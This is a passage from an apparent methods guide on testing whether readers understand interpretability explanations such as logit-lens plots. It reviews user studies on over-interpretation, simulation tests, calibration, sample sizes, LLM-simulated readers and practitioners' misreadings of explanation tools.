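More experienced people sometimes give higher ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) surveyed 128 people, and those who used explanation tools more often also reported more understanding (a correlation of 0.38) and more trust (0.27). Ehsan and colleagues' AI students thought more highly of the robot with unexplained numbers than the online workers did. So adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct a rating for the reader's expertise.

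### Conclusions the explanation does not support

A direct check on the premise needs ratings and a test from the same people. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, collected both from 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw four explanations of models that predict the risk of a disease:

- a bar chart of how important each factor is to the model overall
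- a map of how one person's prediction changes with two of the factors
- a counterfactual, which is a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter the prediction
- the model itself, drawn as a decision tree or written as an equation

The models were simple enough to guarantee that every explanation was faithful, so any mistakes came from the reading.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The first was about something the explanation stated, and the second was about something related that it left open, so the right answer to the second was "cannot infer". For the map, the second statement was that its two factors were the most influential of the seven, but the map gives no information about the other five.

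Participants read the stated content fairly well, with 85 percent right for the map, 68 percent for the bar chart, 53 percent for the counterfactual and 50 percent for the model itself. They did much worse on what the explanations left open, and their best result there was 39 percent, for the counterfactual. "Cannot infer" was the right answer four times out of eight, but participants chose it only 1.9 times on average. Those who read the stated content well were not significantly better at noticing what was missing. With the bar chart and the model itself, participants who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who correctly declined to draw one.

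Participants rated the map and the bar chart easiest to understand, which matches their scores on the stated content, so to that extent their ratings reflected what they understood. The results only partly support Xuan and colleagues' conclusion that explanations that seem easy are also more misleading. People found the counterfactual hard and over-interpreted it least, but they also found the model itself hard and over-interpreted it about as often as the map and the bar chart. With only four kinds of explanation to compare, it is safer to conclude that an "easy" rating does not mean people will avoid over-interpreting the explanation.

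Three of the same researchers later studied how the mistake arises. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. One explanation used curves to show how an applicant's score would change if a single factor changed. All nine tried to work out from the curves which factors mattered most to the current score, which the curves don't show. One reasoned that the factor with the steepest curve must have affected the result most.

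When an explanation lacked the answer participants wanted, they rarely said so and instead made up a rule for extracting it. Showing two more explanations beside the first made the right answer available but did not reliably correct them. Some took any apparent agreement between the charts as proof that their rule worked.

A reader who wants to know how the model arrived at "Rome" could do the same with a logit-lens plot, using the rule that a word in a cell is a step in the model's reasoning. This is an inference, since neither study used such a plot. Some newcomers notice the limit. A philosophy student told Lincroft and colleagues that the logit lens was "only a partial view". Training doesn't guarantee that people will notice it. Earlier research cited by Xuan and colleagues found that data scientists widely misused interpretability tools.

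They then ran an online experiment with 316 people. Each person saw either the curves or a chart of how much each factor had raised or lowered one applicant's score. About a third got the explanation with a short note. Another third could also question a chatbot, which told them when a question couldn't be answered from the explanation, and why. For the rest, the chatbot also supplied a different explanation that contained the answer. Everyone took the same ten-question test on new applicants, without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the right answer was that the explanation didn't contain the information needed.

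| Help before the test | Contributions chart: all questions | Contributions chart: limits recognised | Curves: all questions | Curves: limits recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and note only | 49.3% | 28.7% | 40.1% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states limits | 61.5% | 49.7% | 49.2% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that states limits and adds another explanation | 76.0% | 65.7% | 72.0% | 60.6% |

Some of the improvement may come from extra time, since people with a chatbot took about 16 minutes and the others about 10. They may also have learned from the chatbot that "cannot tell" is often a good answer. But that lesson can't explain all of the improvement, because people with the full chatbot also did better on questions they could answer from the contributions chart (80.4 percent, up from 67.6).

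The satisfaction ratings did not reflect most of this improvement. Test scores rose by 27 and 32 percentage points, but ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not change significantly. People who had learned the limits of the contributions chart from the simpler chatbot answered more questions correctly than people who had seen the chart alone, but gave it lower ratings for sufficient detail. A team using that rating to choose between the two versions would have picked the one that readers understood less well.

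Xuan and colleagues suggest that people who know what is missing from an explanation become more aware that it is incomplete. If so, a caption under the Colosseum readout saying that the readout doesn't show whether the model uses "Italy" could improve understanding while lowering satisfaction, though nobody has tested that caption.

### The illusion of understanding

Over-interpretation is a wrong conclusion about what an explanation shows. People can also feel that they understand something without having drawn any particular conclusion, and realise that they don't understand it only when they have to explain it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on people who turn to chatbots for advice, summarises research by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, who called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Their participants believed they knew how bicycles and zips work, but became much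 less confident when they had to describe the mechanism in detail. The same paper reports that Chromik and colleagues found something similar with explanations of AI systems. Users felt that they understood a model's behaviour but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases.

Fluent text may strengthen the feeling of understanding. Truss and colleagues showed participants charts explaining seven decisions, such as predictions about credit and product defects, with and without a language model's description of the chart. The descriptions raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the system from 3.76 to 4.01. Nearly all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in perceived understanding. They did not test comprehension, and they acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand or may only have made the system's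 decisions seem more credible.

Two details of their results make the second possibility hard to dismiss. First, participants did not spend reliably longer on the pages with added text, although this could also mean that the text saved them the work of decoding the chart. Second, perceived understanding rose almost as much among participants who failed at least one of the three attention checks as among those who passed them all. It rose by 0.38 points among the 75 of 128 who passed, which means it rose by about 0.3 points among the other 53.

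Logit-lens plots carry this danger too. A language model asked to describe the Colosseum readout could well produce the sentence about the model thinking of Italy, and readers would probably find the plot clearer with that sentence added.

### What satisfaction ratings are good for

A low clarity rating is a good reason to revise a plot before spending money on a proper test. In the 2024 study, people said that the counterfactual and the model itself were hard to understand, and they did interpret them poorly. A high rating is a reason to go ahead with the test.

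Ratings also help to predict whether people will use an explanation, which matters because even a perfectly accurate heatmap is useless if readers give up on it. Questions about usefulness may be more informative than questions about ease. In the 2026 experiment, participants rated the chatbot that supplied a further explanation as more useful than the one that only stated limits, and test scores were also higher for the first chatbot. Written comments can be even more informative, because an expert who objects that a plot is incomplete may be able to name what is missing, which an average rating of 3.75 doesn't show.

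If a team has the same readers rate both versions of a plot, as Truss and colleagues did, generous and harsh raters affect both averages equally. Asking readers to explain the plot in their own words first would probably also make their ratings more realistic, given what happened to people's confidence about bicycles. The team should then report that, for instance, "readers found the plot clear", and keep "understood" for readers who have correctly answered questions about it.

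## How to test whether a reader has understood

Asking several kinds of question, from easy to hard, is more useful than giving each reader a single test score, because it shows where each reader starts to fail. With a logit-lens plot, for example, one reader can't find the right cell, while another reads every cell correctly but wrongly concludes that the model worked out the country before the city.

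### Six tests on one readout

All the questions below use the invented Colosseum readout. Researchers have used similar tasks separately, but this set is a proposal that still needs to be tested.

| Test | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read a cell | What does the 0.22 beside "Italy" at layer 20 mean? (four options) | Applied to the state after layer 20, the output step gives "Italy" a 22 percent chance of being the next token |
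| Retell the plot | Explain this readout to a colleague in three or four sentences | "Rome" overtakes "Italy" between layers 20 and 30, with no claim that the model uses "Italy" |
| Predict a changed prompt | In the full plot, the output cell above "the" shows "heart". What comes next if the prompt stops at "The Colosseum is in the"? | "heart" |
| Choose an experiment | A colleague says the model reaches "Rome" by way of "Italy". Which experiment would check this? (four options) | Exchange the "Italy" component at layer 20 for "France" and see whether the output becomes "Paris" |
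| State the limits | True, false or impossible to tell: "Rome" was in second place at layer 20 | Impossible to tell |
| State confidence | How likely is your answer to be right, in percent? (after every question with a right answer) | A figure that matches how often the reader is right |

The wrong options for the cell question should be mistakes readers might really make, such as "the model is 22 percent sure that the Colosseum is in Italy". A reader who picks that one hasn't learned what the numbers mean. A reader who answers correctly may still have understood only the legend.

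Asking readers to explain a plot freely shows how they join its cells into a story. It may also reveal mistakes that multiple-choice questions miss because their writer didn't think of them. But readers with a good memory can do well by repeating a caption that they couldn't apply to anything.

To answer the prediction question, readers have to use what they know to find the answer in the plot. Later tokens don't affect earlier positions, so deleting "city of" can't change the cell above "the". If the software always picks the top token, the text continues with "heart", the token shown in that cell. Asking what follows "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" would be a much worse test, because most people would answer "Paris" without looking at the plot.

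A reader can predict outputs well and still mistake a pattern for a cause, so the experiment question comes next. Its wrong options could be reading the layers between 20 and 30, running the lens on ten other monuments, or asking the model whether it thought of Italy. Each produces more evidence, but none changes the state, so none can show whether later layers use "Italy".

Readers can tell from the wording of the experiment question that the colleague's claim needs checking. The limits question gives no such hint, so it tests whether readers notice a gap by themselves. Most people in Xuan and colleagues' 2024 study failed to do this. The tester should mix in statements that the readout does settle, or readers will soon learn that "impossible to tell" is always right. One such statement is that "Rome" had a probability of 0.30 at layer 20, which is false because the top token had only 0.22.

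How confident readers say they are in each answer separates knowledge from lucky guesses, and firm misreadings from hesitant ones. An auditor who wrongly thinks the readout puts "Rome" second will probably check before writing it down if they are only 40 percent sure, but probably won't if they are 95 percent sure.

### Which tests each audience needs to pass

Machine learning engineers need to pass all six tests. The experiment question matters most for them, since they use a plot to decide what to change or test next.

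Software engineers outside machine learning can skip the experiment question if someone else runs the patching experiments. They still need the prediction and limits questions, because a reader who thinks that one clear plot about the Colosseum also holds for other monuments will put too few checks around the model.

For non-engineers, the essential tests are reading a cell, retelling the plot, stating its limits and stating confidence. Retelling is especially important because auditors, lawyers and journalists pass on what they read. An auditor who can't design a swap test can ask an engineer for one if they notice that the claim needs it. Non-engineers need the prediction question only if they have to predict what the model will do with new inputs.

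The number of right answers needed to pass is a matter of judgement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concedes that such thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and need to be adjusted with experience. A team could reasonably require a higher score from someone who signs a safety report than from someone who is curious about chatbots.

### Three levels of evaluation

The idea of testing explanations by what people can do with them is older than most work on language models. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim objected that researchers mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation.

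| Level | Who takes part | Example for a logit-lens plot |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People doing the real task | Engineers use the plot to find out why a model misplaces a landmark |
| Human-grounded | People, often lay people, doing a simplified task | Readers answer questions about the Colosseum readout |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody, because a formal measure stands in for people | A program counts the cells in the plot |

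Counting cells is reasonable only after experiments with people have shown that plots with fewer cells are easier to understand. For tests in a real application, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the explanation with one that a person has written for the same task. Their general rule is that the claim should match the evaluation. Good answers about the Colosseum support the claim that readers understand the readout, but the claim that engineers fix models faster with it needs a trial with engineers who are fixing models.

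"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" suggests three tasks for human-grounded evaluation. In the simplest, people choose the better of two explanations, which measures satisfaction. In forward simulation, people get an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also get the output and say how the input would have to change to produce a different one.

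### The first controlled simulation tests

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) gave these proposed tests to 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They collected 2,166 predictions about two models' outputs. One model labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

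In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output and predicted its output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal supplied the edits themselves because having students invent them would have been harder at scale.

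They took four precautions that earlier studies had not combined:

- They kept the explained examples separate from the test questions, since many explanations state the model's output.
- They measured how well students did before seeing any explanation.
- They chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which meant that students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer every time.
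- They made students answer every question, so that an explanation that applied to only a few inputs gained no advantage.

Before seeing any explanations, students were right about 63 percent of the time on reviews and 71 percent on incomes. Only two of 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement with explanations. LIME, the method that highlighted words in Nimmo and colleagues' study, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, and a method that showed students a similar typical example raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. The other 18 comparisons were inconclusive, with margins of error of roughly 8 to 13 points. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about one in 20 comparisons would look significant by chance even if no method worked, so the two positive results are tentative.

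One of their examples shows why a correct explanation may not help. The model had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. One method explained this with the rule that if a review contains "bittersweet", the output is positive. The edited version had "teary" in place of "bittersweet", so the rule no longer applied and students couldn't use it to predict the output. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this sentence were right.

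Hase and Bansal go a little too far in attributing any improvement between rounds to the explanations, because students also saw the same material and questions a second time. A group that repeated both rounds without explanations would have shown how much students improve through practice alone. The study also found no sign that students who rated an explanation highly predicted better with it.

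### Simulation tests in 2025 and 2026

The same basic measure appears in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, whose evaluation protocol defines an explanation's utility as the difference it makes to people's predictions on new inputs:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

If 70 percent of readers predict correctly with a plot and 55 percent without it, the plot's utility is 15 percentage points. In the protocol's three other tasks, people identify the cause of a model's error, propose a fix, and write their own explanations of the same component so that researchers can measure how much they agree. Readers don't have to say what an explanation leaves open in any of the four tasks. A plot that led every reader to the same unsupported explanation about Italy would score well on agreement.

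Each question in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) combined several tests. Participants saw a language model, described to them as a "robot", answer a yes-or-no question, then predicted its answer to a variant. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. The instructions were to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasons.

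The model's explanations of its own answers improved people's predictions. Such explanations may not match what the model computes, so a good simulation score doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. How much the explanations helped also depended on how Hong and Roth had changed the question. They ran the same test with language models as judges. When the variant included extra background facts, the stronger judge was already right 63 percent of the time without an explanation, which left less room for improvement than other variants did. So a team should pilot its questions without the plot and drop those that nearly everyone gets right.

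### Setting up a fair comparison

A team testing whether a new caption for the Colosseum plot helps needs one group of readers with the old caption and one with the new. To find out whether the plot itself helps, it also needs a third group that sees only the prompt and the output. That group can't answer the cell question, so the team has to compare it with the others on tasks such as prediction and choosing an experiment.

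Some studies don't include a group that sees no explanations. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, showed 98 people a model's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script, and asked whether each was right. Everyone also saw three similar digits, selected by one of two methods. The design was otherwise good, because participants had no prior knowledge of the script, half of the 36 readings were wrong, and the researchers measured accuracy separately from helpfulness and trust. With the paper's new method, people rated the wrong readings as less correct (2.49 on a five-point scale, against 2.83) and the right readings about the same. This shows which method worked better, but not whether either was better than seeing no examples.

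The team should assign readers to versions at random, because readers who choose their own version may differ in ways that affect their scores. It should randomize separately within each audience so that every version gets a similar mix. Random groups can still differ by chance. When Lincroft and colleagues compared their tool with another in a trial of 61 people, the two groups' interest in learning about AI differed by about two thirds of a standard deviation. They had measured interest beforehand, so they could check whether it affected the result. They also excluded four people who had resubmitted the screening survey with different answers until they qualified.

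The test cases must be new to the readers, and preferably different in kind from the examples in the explanation. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations, used test questions from a different distribution than the explained ones, because otherwise a predictor can fill in the gaps between familiar cases without understanding the model. Readers whose explanation used an example about the Colosseum could get a prompt about a chemical element or a line of verse. Some prompts should be ones that the model gets wrong, for the reason Hase and Bansal gave.

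Two people should mark each retelling independently, using a written key and without knowing which version the reader saw. For the Colosseum example, a reader could earn one point each for saying that the words are predictions of the next token, that "Italy" had a probability of only 22 percent, and that "Rome" overtook it after layer 20, and lose one for claiming that the model used "Italy". Careful markers can still disagree. In Lincroft and colleagues' study, two researchers independently sorted participants' comments into themes. Their agreement was 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, below the conventional thresholds, and they had to settle their differences by discussion. Language models could mark faster, but they rated explanations more generously than people did in Chouman and colleagues' study, so a person should check a sample of their marks.

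The marking key may also be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system's explanations of model components with those published by human experts. Experts had described one component as attending to the previous token, but when the team checked 150 texts, that token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. The key should therefore include only what the readout and any patching results establish, since a reader who disagrees with an expert's explanation may be right.

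The questions must also make sense to every group. One question in Lincroft and colleagues' trial depended on a term that only one of the two tools had taught. If only one caption uses "residual stream", a question can use "the model's internal numbers at this point" instead.

### Correcting for guesses

On a question with four options, a reader who knows nothing is right a quarter of the time. If 40 percent of readers answer correctly, some of them were lucky. With $p$ for the share of right answers and $k$ for the number of options, the usual correction is

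$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k} = \frac{0.40 - 0.25}{0.75} = 0.20$$

So only about 20 of 100 readers knew the answer. The other 80 guessed, and a quarter of them, another 20, happened to be right.

This correction assumes that readers either know the answer or guess evenly among the options. Readers with a misconception do neither, and enough of them can push the score below chance. If only 10 percent choose the right option out of four, the corrected share is minus 20 percent. No real share of readers can be negative, but the result is a useful sign that one of the wrong options is very attractive, and the tester should check which one.

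The correction for guessing matters even more for questions with three options, such as true, false and impossible to tell. It lowers the best score on unstated content in Xuan and colleagues' 2024 study from 39 percent to about 9 percent. Adding "I don't know" as an option reduces guessing, but its wording must distinguish it from "impossible to tell from the plot", which is a claim about the plot and can be right.

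### Measuring calibration

The simplest measure of calibration is mean confidence minus accuracy. A reader who answers ten questions with an average confidence of 85 percent and gets six right has a gap of 85 − 60 = 25 percentage points, which indicates overconfidence. A negative gap indicates underconfidence. Accuracy here should not be corrected for guessing, because someone who guesses among four options and reports 25 percent confidence will be right about 25 percent of the time and is therefore well calibrated.

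A reader's average confidence can match their accuracy even when they are more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, which is a serious problem. Suppose two readers each get six out of ten answers right. The first gives 60 percent confidence for every answer, while the second gives 50 percent for each right answer and 75 percent for each wrong one. Both have an average confidence of 60 percent, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero for both. The tester should therefore also compare average confidence on right and wrong answers.

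Confidence has to be given as a percentage to be comparable with test scores. Lincroft and colleagues asked people to rate their understanding of nine topics from 1 to 5, then converted the ratings to the same range as the test scores to plot them together. They point out that a rating of 3 doesn't mean a 50 percent chance of being right. Fifteen of the 61 participants also gave all nine topics the same rating, so their ratings don't show which topics they understood better. Asking for confidence after each question probably makes such uniform ratings less likely.

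### How many readers a study needs

Suppose 60 percent of readers answer the limits question correctly with the old caption, and the team hopes that the new one will raise this to 80 percent. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting such a rise (the study's power) at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. The number of readers in each group is then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24 + 0.16)}{0.04} = 78.4$$

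The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. Rounding up gives 79 readers per group, or 158 in all, though other versions of the formula give a few more. With only 20 readers per group, the study would miss a real rise of this size about seven times out of ten. Detecting a smaller improvement takes many more readers, such as 353 per group for a rise from 60 to 70 percent.

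Those figures are for one question per reader. Asking more questions helps, but ten answers from one person give less information than one answer each from ten people, because someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the next one right. If the correlation between a reader's answers is 0.3, which is only an assumption, ten answers from one reader give about as much information as one answer each from 2.7 readers. The team would then need about 30 people per group. To draw conclusions about other questions, it would also have to use a statistical model that allows for differences between questions, as Lincroft and colleagues did.

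With 61 people and 13 questions, their trial could reliably detect only a difference of at least 2.2 questions (17 percentage points). The difference they found was smaller, so they rightly did not claim that one tool was better or that the two were equally good. Most teams would struggle to recruit 158 machine learning engineers, so studies of that audience will often be able only to detect large effects or to find problems without measuring them.

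### What five readers can show

Finding problems takes far fewer people. A tester can ask five readers to think aloud as they work through the plot, and note where each goes wrong. If 30 percent of readers would make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of the five makes it is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83 percent. For a mistake that 10 percent would make, the chance is 41 percent. Five readers will probably reveal the common misreadings but miss many of the rarer ones.

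Tests with only a few readers can't show how common a mistake is. If four out of five readers answer a question correctly, the true share who would do so could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 99 percent. Small tests also can't show that a new caption is better than the old one. When nine people rated an early version of Lincroft and colleagues' tool, the researchers used the score to find problems rather than to measure usability. They removed an orange highlight that users had found confusing.

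Readers who think aloud may also be more careful than those who read silently, for the same reason that describing a bicycle made people less confident. Small studies are best for finding out what to ask in a larger one. Xuan and colleagues used nine interviews this way for their 2026 experiment.

### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Recruiting 158 readers is expensive, so some researchers have tried language models instead. A program shows the model an explanation, asks it the questions a person would get, and repeats this hundreds of times. *ConSim* (2025) used these simulated users to compare explanations on a large scale. It presents the results as an approximation that can justify paying for a human study, not as a replacement for one.

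*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), the broadest recent test, gives qualified support for using models in place of people. It adapted five published studies with people, ran them on 14 models, and compared how each model ranked the explanations with how people had ranked them. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Individual models ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini, and more capable models were not reliably better. Claude 4.8 Opus scored 0.61 overall but −0.50 on a task in which users tried to improve a classifier.

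The average correlation of 0.65 is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and half of all random orderings of three things have a rank correlation of 0.5 or more with the correct one. The differences in people's scores between conditions were also sometimes small. In one of these three studies, people scored 63.6, 61.4 and 59.0 percent, so the "correct" order may itself be partly chance. The study with six conditions is more convincing, with an average correlation of 0.76, but it measured how willing people were to watch a film, not how well they understood an explanation.

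Kenny and colleagues explain that a simulated reader can rank captions correctly even when its scores are wrong, if its errors are similar for each caption. Suppose people score 70 percent with one caption and 60 with another. A simulated reader that scores 20 points too high on both still ranks them correctly. If it scores 5 points too high on the first and 25 on the second, it gets 75 and 85 and ranks the worse caption higher. Simulated scores therefore don't show whether real readers would reach a pass mark. The rankings are most trustworthy when the versions are very different, so the method is poorly suited to comparing two captions that differ by one sentence.

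A simulated reader may also predict a model's outputs without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier was wrong on half of the chosen test cases, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50 percent. With no explanations or examples, the simulators scored above 70 percent on several datasets, so they must have shared at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes there, presumably because the same texts are hard for both. Adding explanations made little difference. In a task about telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, the average score was exactly the same with a relevant description of "dentist" (teeth, dentistry) as with a useless one (scholarship, professor).

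Hiding the names of the classes didn't solve the problem, because simulators then did best with an "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which class. Poché and colleagues tested only models of up to 15 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning, and more capable simulators may well need an explanation less. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15.

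Whether an explanation helps can depend on which simulator reads it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a test with five simulators of varying strength. Explanations from a model trained to explain its own behaviour helped the weak simulators and hurt the strong ones. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and a strong simulator had more accuracy to lose by believing them.

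For logit-lens plots, the main difficulty is probably the language model's prior exposure to the method. Its training data may include many descriptions of the method, and telling the model to act as a pharmacist who has never seen such a plot doesn't remove what it learned from them. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their system, had memorised published results for at least one of their tasks. Simulated people can also be shallow in ways unrelated to expertise. Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* and found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from simulating them accurately.

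Simulated readers are more useful for testing the questions than for testing the plot. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes reading simulated respondents' reasoning to check whether they interpret a question as intended, before any person sees it. If several of them take "What does the model predict at layer 20?" to mean the final output, the question needs rewording, regardless of what they know about transformers. A team can fix such faults in an afternoon, then use its five human volunteers to find misreadings of the plot itself.

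## Machine learning engineers

A logit-lens plot probably needs a caption and a test even when its readers are machine learning engineers. They know what layers and softmax are and read charts as part of their job, but studies of practitioners suggest that they still need help. They are most likely to go wrong by concluding more than the plot supports, sometimes after reading its values correctly.

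### Six planted problems

Kaur, Nori and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They observed 11 people with machine learning experience at a large technology company. Each person received a printed tutorial, a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and plots explaining the model. Six people used a generalised additive model (GAM), which computes a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so people can plot and read each curve on its own. The other five used SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

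The researchers had interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, and they built six such problems into the exercise.

| Problem | Form it took in the exercise | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to the average, 38, for a tenth of high earners | 4 |
| Outdated data | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different names for federal employees | 1 |
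| Redundant inputs | Two columns with the same information about education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours in broad bands such as 30–60 | 3 |
| Too few examples | A request to improve the model on the basis of 20 errors | 8 |

On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. The two problems that most participants noticed could be found without spotting anything wrong in a plot. The other four were in the data, and participants made only 11 of the 44 possible discoveries of these. Yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

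The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the plot of age against income. One participant noticed it and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that the result agreed with the plot and reported the highest possible confidence. The agreement proved little, because the test used the same faulty data as the model.

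To measure such mistakes on a larger scale, the researchers also surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. They showed 97 of them scrambled plots, with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations, and rated the model as about equally ready for deployment. About two thirds of all respondents gave a favourable deployment rating.

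Only 5.6 percent of respondents accurately described the score axis in charts of single predictions, and only 1.9 percent did so for each of the other two kinds of chart. Some repeated the axis title as their description. About half showed no understanding of the axis, and many of these mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data.

Respondents with more machine learning experience generally read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, but there were exceptions. One respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience looked at scrambled plots and saw no "red flags".

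### Faster answers, but fewer right ones

Everyone in the 2020 study was given plots, so it could not show whether the plots helped. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, included a group that was not given plots in an experiment with 119 practitioners. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about a similar model and the same census data, which contained two of the earlier problems. One group had no ready-made explanations but could write code to produce them, with hints on where to start. Two groups had static plots, and two had interactive tools from Microsoft and Google.

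| Group | Minutes spent | Right answers | Mental effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 |
| GAM plots | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 |
| SHAP plots | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's interactive tool (GAM) | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 |
| Google's interactive tool (SHAP) | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 |

These scores are worse than they look, because each question had five options and two counted as right, so someone choosing at random would average 40 percent. After a correction for guessing, the groups with tools scored between 2 and 7 percent, compared with 32 percent for the group without them. The people with tools may not have been guessing, since many chose a wrong answer that the chart made look obvious.

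Kaur and colleagues explain this as satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough. People given a finished chart can stop early, while people who have to write code and read documentation keep looking. The experiment can't separate the benefit of doing the work from the benefit of spending 15 more minutes on the problem. Either way, the result is evidence against handing engineers a finished chart and expecting them to investigate further.

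More experienced practitioners were only slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that looked obvious from the chart. Across all groups, people who were more confident in their answers tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.25), perhaps partly because the group without tools was both less confident and more accurate.

In the 2020 survey, by contrast, confidence in understanding the plots was associated with higher accuracy (0.49). The two results are compatible because the 2020 questions asked people to read something off a chart, such as the third most important input, while the 2024 questions asked for conclusions about the data and the model. Similarly, an engineer who is rightly confident that "Italy" has 22 percent at layer 20 could still be wrong to feel confident about what the model does with it.

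### Practitioners and the insides of models

Both studies used models that predict income from a table of data. There is much less evidence about practitioners who look inside language models. The closest recent study, *From Attribution to Action* (2026), used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers as they investigated two of CLIP's faults. In one task, words written across an image misled the model. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one.

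The eight participants first saw a ranking of the model's internal components by their estimated contribution to the answer, then received sliders for turning components up or down. With the ranking alone, all eight reasoned from associations, and the two who expressed strong trust did so because the explanation seemed plausible. After using the sliders, six based their trust on how the model responded. Without prompting, five pointed out limits to their causal claims, and three warned that correcting the answer for one image did not show that the same change would work on others.

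These engineers were more careful than most of those in the 2020 study. However, everyone used the sliders second, so practice may explain some of the change. The faults were also easy to see in the images. All eight engineers corrected both faults, but one fixed the first on the fourth attempt without identifying the fault or the component that caused it. A successful intervention therefore doesn't show that the engineer understood what went wrong.

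Only one of the eight understood the slider's scale, on which −1 removed a component and +1 doubled it. Most of the others thought they were adjusting the model's weights, the permanent numbers it had learned, but the slider changed only the model's internal state for one image.

Evidence on explanations of language models comes mostly from students. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) gave 18 computer science undergraduates a tool that explains a language model's internals with charts and AI-written text. Students at every level of experience answered at least 95 percent of the questions correctly. Eidt and Feldhus suggest that the tool reduced barriers for novices, but the questions may just have been easy, and there was no comparison group without the text. The students found a heatmap of how input words influenced output words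 the hardest part to use. Logit-lens plots are also heatmaps, so they may also be hard to use.

A survey suggests that some habits from 2020 persist. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method (*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, 2026). Sixteen had chosen the method partly because it was popular. Eight had either not checked whether the explanation was faithful or assumed that it was, and 15 did not know how to check its quality. Even so, 26 found explanations at least moderately helpful. The sample is small, and people who like such tools may have been more willing to answer.

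### How an engineer could over-read the logit lens

None of these studies gave practitioners a logit-lens plot, so the claim that engineers would make similar mistakes with one is an inference. Three mistakes seem especially likely.

An engineer might assume that a result from one prompt applies generally. For example, the Colosseum readout could suggest that the model finds cities by first identifying the country, but it covers only one landmark. Only three of the eight participants raised the same problem, when they warned against generalising from one corrected image.

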